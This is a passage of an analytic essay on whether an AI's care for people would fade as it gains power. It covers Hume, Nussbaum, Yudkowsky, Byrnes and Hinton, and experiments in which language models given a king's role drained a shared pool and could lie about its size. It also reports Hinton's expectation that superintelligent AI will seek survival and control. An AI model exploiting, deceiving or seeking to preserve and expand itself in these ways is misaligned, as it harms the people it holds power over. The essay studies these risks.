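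A machine that stops learning when its makers release it could keep its habit of caring indefinitely. But after seeing it behave kindly for years, the makers might become less vigilant and train it again once it had become hard to harm. The habit would be most likely to disappear during that new training.

### Hume and Nussbaum on the strong and the weak

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines a rational species living among humans but so weak that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not owe them justice. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac takes this to mean that justice requires rough equality of power.

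People might be the weak species next to a very capable machine. On Hume's view, their safety would then depend entirely on whether the machine was kind, because they could not count on it to respect their property or keep its promises.

Hume was also describing how people ought to treat the weak, not how they do. In the same passage, he says that superiority over American Indians had led Europeans to throw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. In the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that we sympathize more easily with those who resemble us. A machine with needs unlike ours might therefore feel little sympathy for us even if its strength did not matter.

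Martha Nussbaum goes further than Hume. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), she allows that an all-knowing and loving god could feel compassion for mortals without thinking about any risk to itself. In her view, compassion requires that the sufferer's welfare matter to whoever feels it.

If Nussbaum is right, an invulnerable machine need not be callous. But the god in the example is loving by definition, while a machine's makers have to make people's welfare one of its goals. If they did that only by making the machine vulnerable, the example gives no reason to think its concern would last once it became hard to harm.

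### Whether machines would inherit corruption by power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the comparison with kings. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argues that the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation. Would-be rulers sincerely believe they will serve the tribe better than the current ones, but once in power they enjoy it and start to favor themselves and their families, because ancestors who did so left more descendants. He says that for a Friendly AI, one built to have good goals, to be corrupted by power "would be like it starting to bleed red blood."

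One reader, Phil Goetz, replied that Yudkowsky had offered a just-so story about tribes without defining "corrupt" or showing that powerful people are more corrupt. The experiments give some support to that complaint. If people had a strong adaptation of this kind, one might expect power to reduce helping fairly reliably, but the pooled experiments found no overall effect. But corruption also includes things those experiments did not measure, such as taking bribes and refusing to leave office.

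A machine might also exploit people without any such adaptation. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* points out that once you have enough power over someone, you often gain more by exploiting them than by cooperating. A tendency to do so may have evolved over many generations, but a machine that plans well could work out the advantage quickly. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a Friendly AI would not count exploitation as a gain, because it values the people it would be exploiting.

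That answer assumes that the machine's concern is already secure, and the fading-concern argument gives reason to doubt that. The hospital robot can stop helping without being corrupted by power as humans are, because it follows the same rule when v is 0.1 as it did when v was 1. Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to expect machines to copy human rulers automatically, but that reason does not protect against a goal that was badly designed from the start.

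### Building social motives into the reward

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes proposes building concern for others directly into the reward of a future AI that learns as the brain does, using two kinds of reward based on human ones. With Sympathy Reward, the machine is rewarded when it thinks that someone it regards as a friend is happy and penalized when it thinks the friend is suffering. With Approval Reward, it is rewarded when such a person thinks well of it. Byrnes believes that people also have drives to see enemies suffer and to pick fights with them, and would leave those out.

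Sympathy Reward is a separate reward like the one in the last row of the hospital example, so the machine wouldn't have to be vulnerable to have it. But it would need concepts of human emotions. It could form these from emotions of its own, or programmers could look for them inside a machine that had watched many videos of people. Byrnes leans toward the second method but isn't sure whether other parts of the plan need a machine with humanlike emotions.

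The obvious danger of Sympathy Reward is that a powerful machine could satisfy it by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would prevent this, because in people it leads to pride in being honest and in respecting what others want.

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether such pride would survive an extreme imbalance of power. People may behave well partly because they might get caught, and a superintelligent machine could make plans that left no chance of getting caught. But some people try to live up to a cartoon character, who can't catch them misbehaving. Byrnes also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who in his view stayed fairly sane and humble despite holding a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years. One politician is weak evidence, especially one who still faced elections. Byrnes concludes that motives can survive great differences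 in power, but only in certain setups.

Sympathy might be less robust than pride. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that a person's physical arousal on seeing someone else multiplies the sympathy they feel, and that this arousal depends on how important the other person seems. If so, a director who hardly needs the cleaner will feel less sympathy for the cleaner, even though the basic drive is the same.

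An engineer who copied human sympathy closely could copy this multiplier too. In the hospital example, the separate reward was worth 1.2. If the robot came to see patients as half as important, the reward would fall to 0.6, and an invulnerable robot would no longer give up 1 to help them. The engineer could hold the multiplier constant, but would first have to discover that it existed.

*Social drives 1* also describes ways of avoiding sympathy, such as looking away or deciding that the sufferer is really fine. A more capable machine would have more ways to avoid sympathy, and might find better excuses for doing so.

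### Hinton's mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, has proposed a different human model, that of a mother and her baby. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025), published in Fortune, reports that Hinton told a conference that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead relate to it as a baby does to its mother. According to the article, he expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and to gain more control, and says that a baby controlling its mother is the only known case of a less intelligent being swaying a more intelligent one.

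A mother's care for her baby is a good counterexample to the first step of the fading-concern argument, at least if that step is meant to cover all concern. Her care doesn't rest on fear for herself, and she may care more because the baby is helpless. Batson's finding that nurturance predicted empathy for strangers suggests that this kind of care can extend beyond one's own children.

Mothers are still vulnerable, though, and a baby's death is one of the worst things that can happen to them. Nobody has seen maternal care in a being that nothing could hurt. Parents also tend to care most about their own children, and it is unclear what would make a machine regard eight billion strangers as its own. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he did not know how to build maternal instincts into a machine but thought it vital to find out.

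The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A loving mother takes scissors away from her child even if the child objects. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother." Hinton means that as an advantage, but it would be a serious drawback if the mother were wrong about what was good for us. So even if his proposal solved the problem of fading concern, people could be well cared for and still have very little say in their own lives.

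### Language models with power over others

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they have power or rank. In the most relevant of these tests, from *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model took money from a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapsed if they left less than $12. In each round, every copy earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained.

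In the basic game, all four chose at once and could take up to $30 each. In the second, a "boss" had the same limit but chose last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chose last but could take everything that was left. In the final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. Borah ran each game five times with each of 11 models. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds for six of the models.

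| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 11 models, survival in the three unequal games averaged 64.9 percent lower than among equals. Borah concludes that cooperation in current models is fragile and doesn't carry over to unequal settings.

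This is a large effect, but it may not be a loss of consideration, because even a selfish king would have kept the pool going if it were sensible. For every $3 a player took, it earned $1 and lost 75 cents of its share of the pool, a net gain of 25 cents. Each of the other three players lost 75 cents. Taking a lot was therefore inconsiderate, but over 12 rounds it was also foolish. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about $73 in the first round and ended the game with roughly $25, while the same model's equals earned about $258 each.

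Borah replies that weak reasoning can't explain the collapses, because the models did well on separate questions about the game. On those questions, all six models in the table chose the sustainable strategy over immediate profit at least 92 percent of the time. But a model can answer such questions correctly and still not apply the answers while playing.

The last round is a better test of consideration, because holding back no longer protects future income. In runs that lasted, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the last round and then took a large share, which looks like self-interest. But equals may do the same. Equals played by GPT-5 and Llama took more than a fair share in 8.3 percent of their turns, or one round in twelve, probably the last.

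Borah also compares the models with 19 human kings from an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Human kings took $18.16 on average, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in their first round and o3's took $12.60. This comparison may overstate the models' restraint, since the humans played only once and had no later rounds to protect.

Two people also read samples of the models' reasoning and classified each as prosocial or self-interested. GPT-5's reasoning was prosocial 80 percent of the time as a boss, 25 percent as a king and never as a king who could lie. But the prosocial share also fell among its subordinates, from 90 percent to 35 and then 31, often because they saw no point in cooperating with an unrestrained king. The o3 model was more prosocial as a boss or an ordinary king than as a subordinate. These figures need checking, because Borah reports ten samples for each role in each game, and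 some of the percentages, such as 87, can't come from ten samples.

Other studies measured behavior less closely related to concern for others. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models hold conversations in roles of unequal status, such as a principal and a teacher. In most models, high-status speakers said "we" more and "I" less, as powerful people do, and were more persuasive. Low-status speakers did not reliably match their partner's style more than high-status speakers did, although people with less power are thought to do so.

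Labels of rank don't always affect models. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), giving high status to the weaker of two models made no difference, and each deferred to the other about 75 percent of the time. An experimenter who tells a model that it is important should therefore check whether this has any effect before measuring the model's empathy.

None of these experiments gave a model power and then measured its concern for someone who was suffering. They also did not vary vulnerability in the sense that matters for homeostatic agents, because the models had no internal quantities to keep near a set level.

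### Imitating powerful people

A language model might behave less considerately when it has power simply because it learned from human writing, which contains many heartless kings and bullying managers. For example, *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) examines what leads to abuse in 2,000 conversations between one AI agent playing a prison guard and another playing a prisoner. A model that plays a cruel guard may be drawing on the many accounts of the 1971 Stanford prison experiment.

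Models seem to pick up links between feelings and generosity from text. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models split sums of $5 to $15 with another player who could not refuse the offer or retaliate. Cues of sadness made the models that reason before answering give more, as such cues do with people. This could happen without the models being sad, and a model that became selfish after reading that it was king may not have become any safer from harm.

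Borah tried to rule out imitation in two models by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names such as "Agent D." GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool and GPT-4o still preserved it, so those words did not cause the behavior. But the instructions still described a player who moved last and could take everything, which a model could recognize without the word "king."

Imitation and lost vulnerability would have different causes and remedies. Imitation depends on what the model reads about its position, so a fragile machine could start to care less as soon as someone told it that it was in charge. If writers have exaggerated how much power corrupts people, the model could imitate that exaggeration. Training on stories of considerate rulers might reduce this loss of concern. A homeostatic agent trained without any text could still lose concern that was grounded in its vulnerability, and better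 stories would not help unless they changed its reward.

An experiment could separate the effects of imitation and vulnerability by building a homeostatic agent that also understands language. Some copies would read that they were in charge, and others would read that they were not. Half of each group would have plentiful energy and half would have barely enough. If imitation mattered, the description would change how much the copies helped. If vulnerability mattered, copies that had read the same description would help different amounts depending on their energy supply. As in a fairer version of Sanyal's test, every copy would have to give up the same amount to help.
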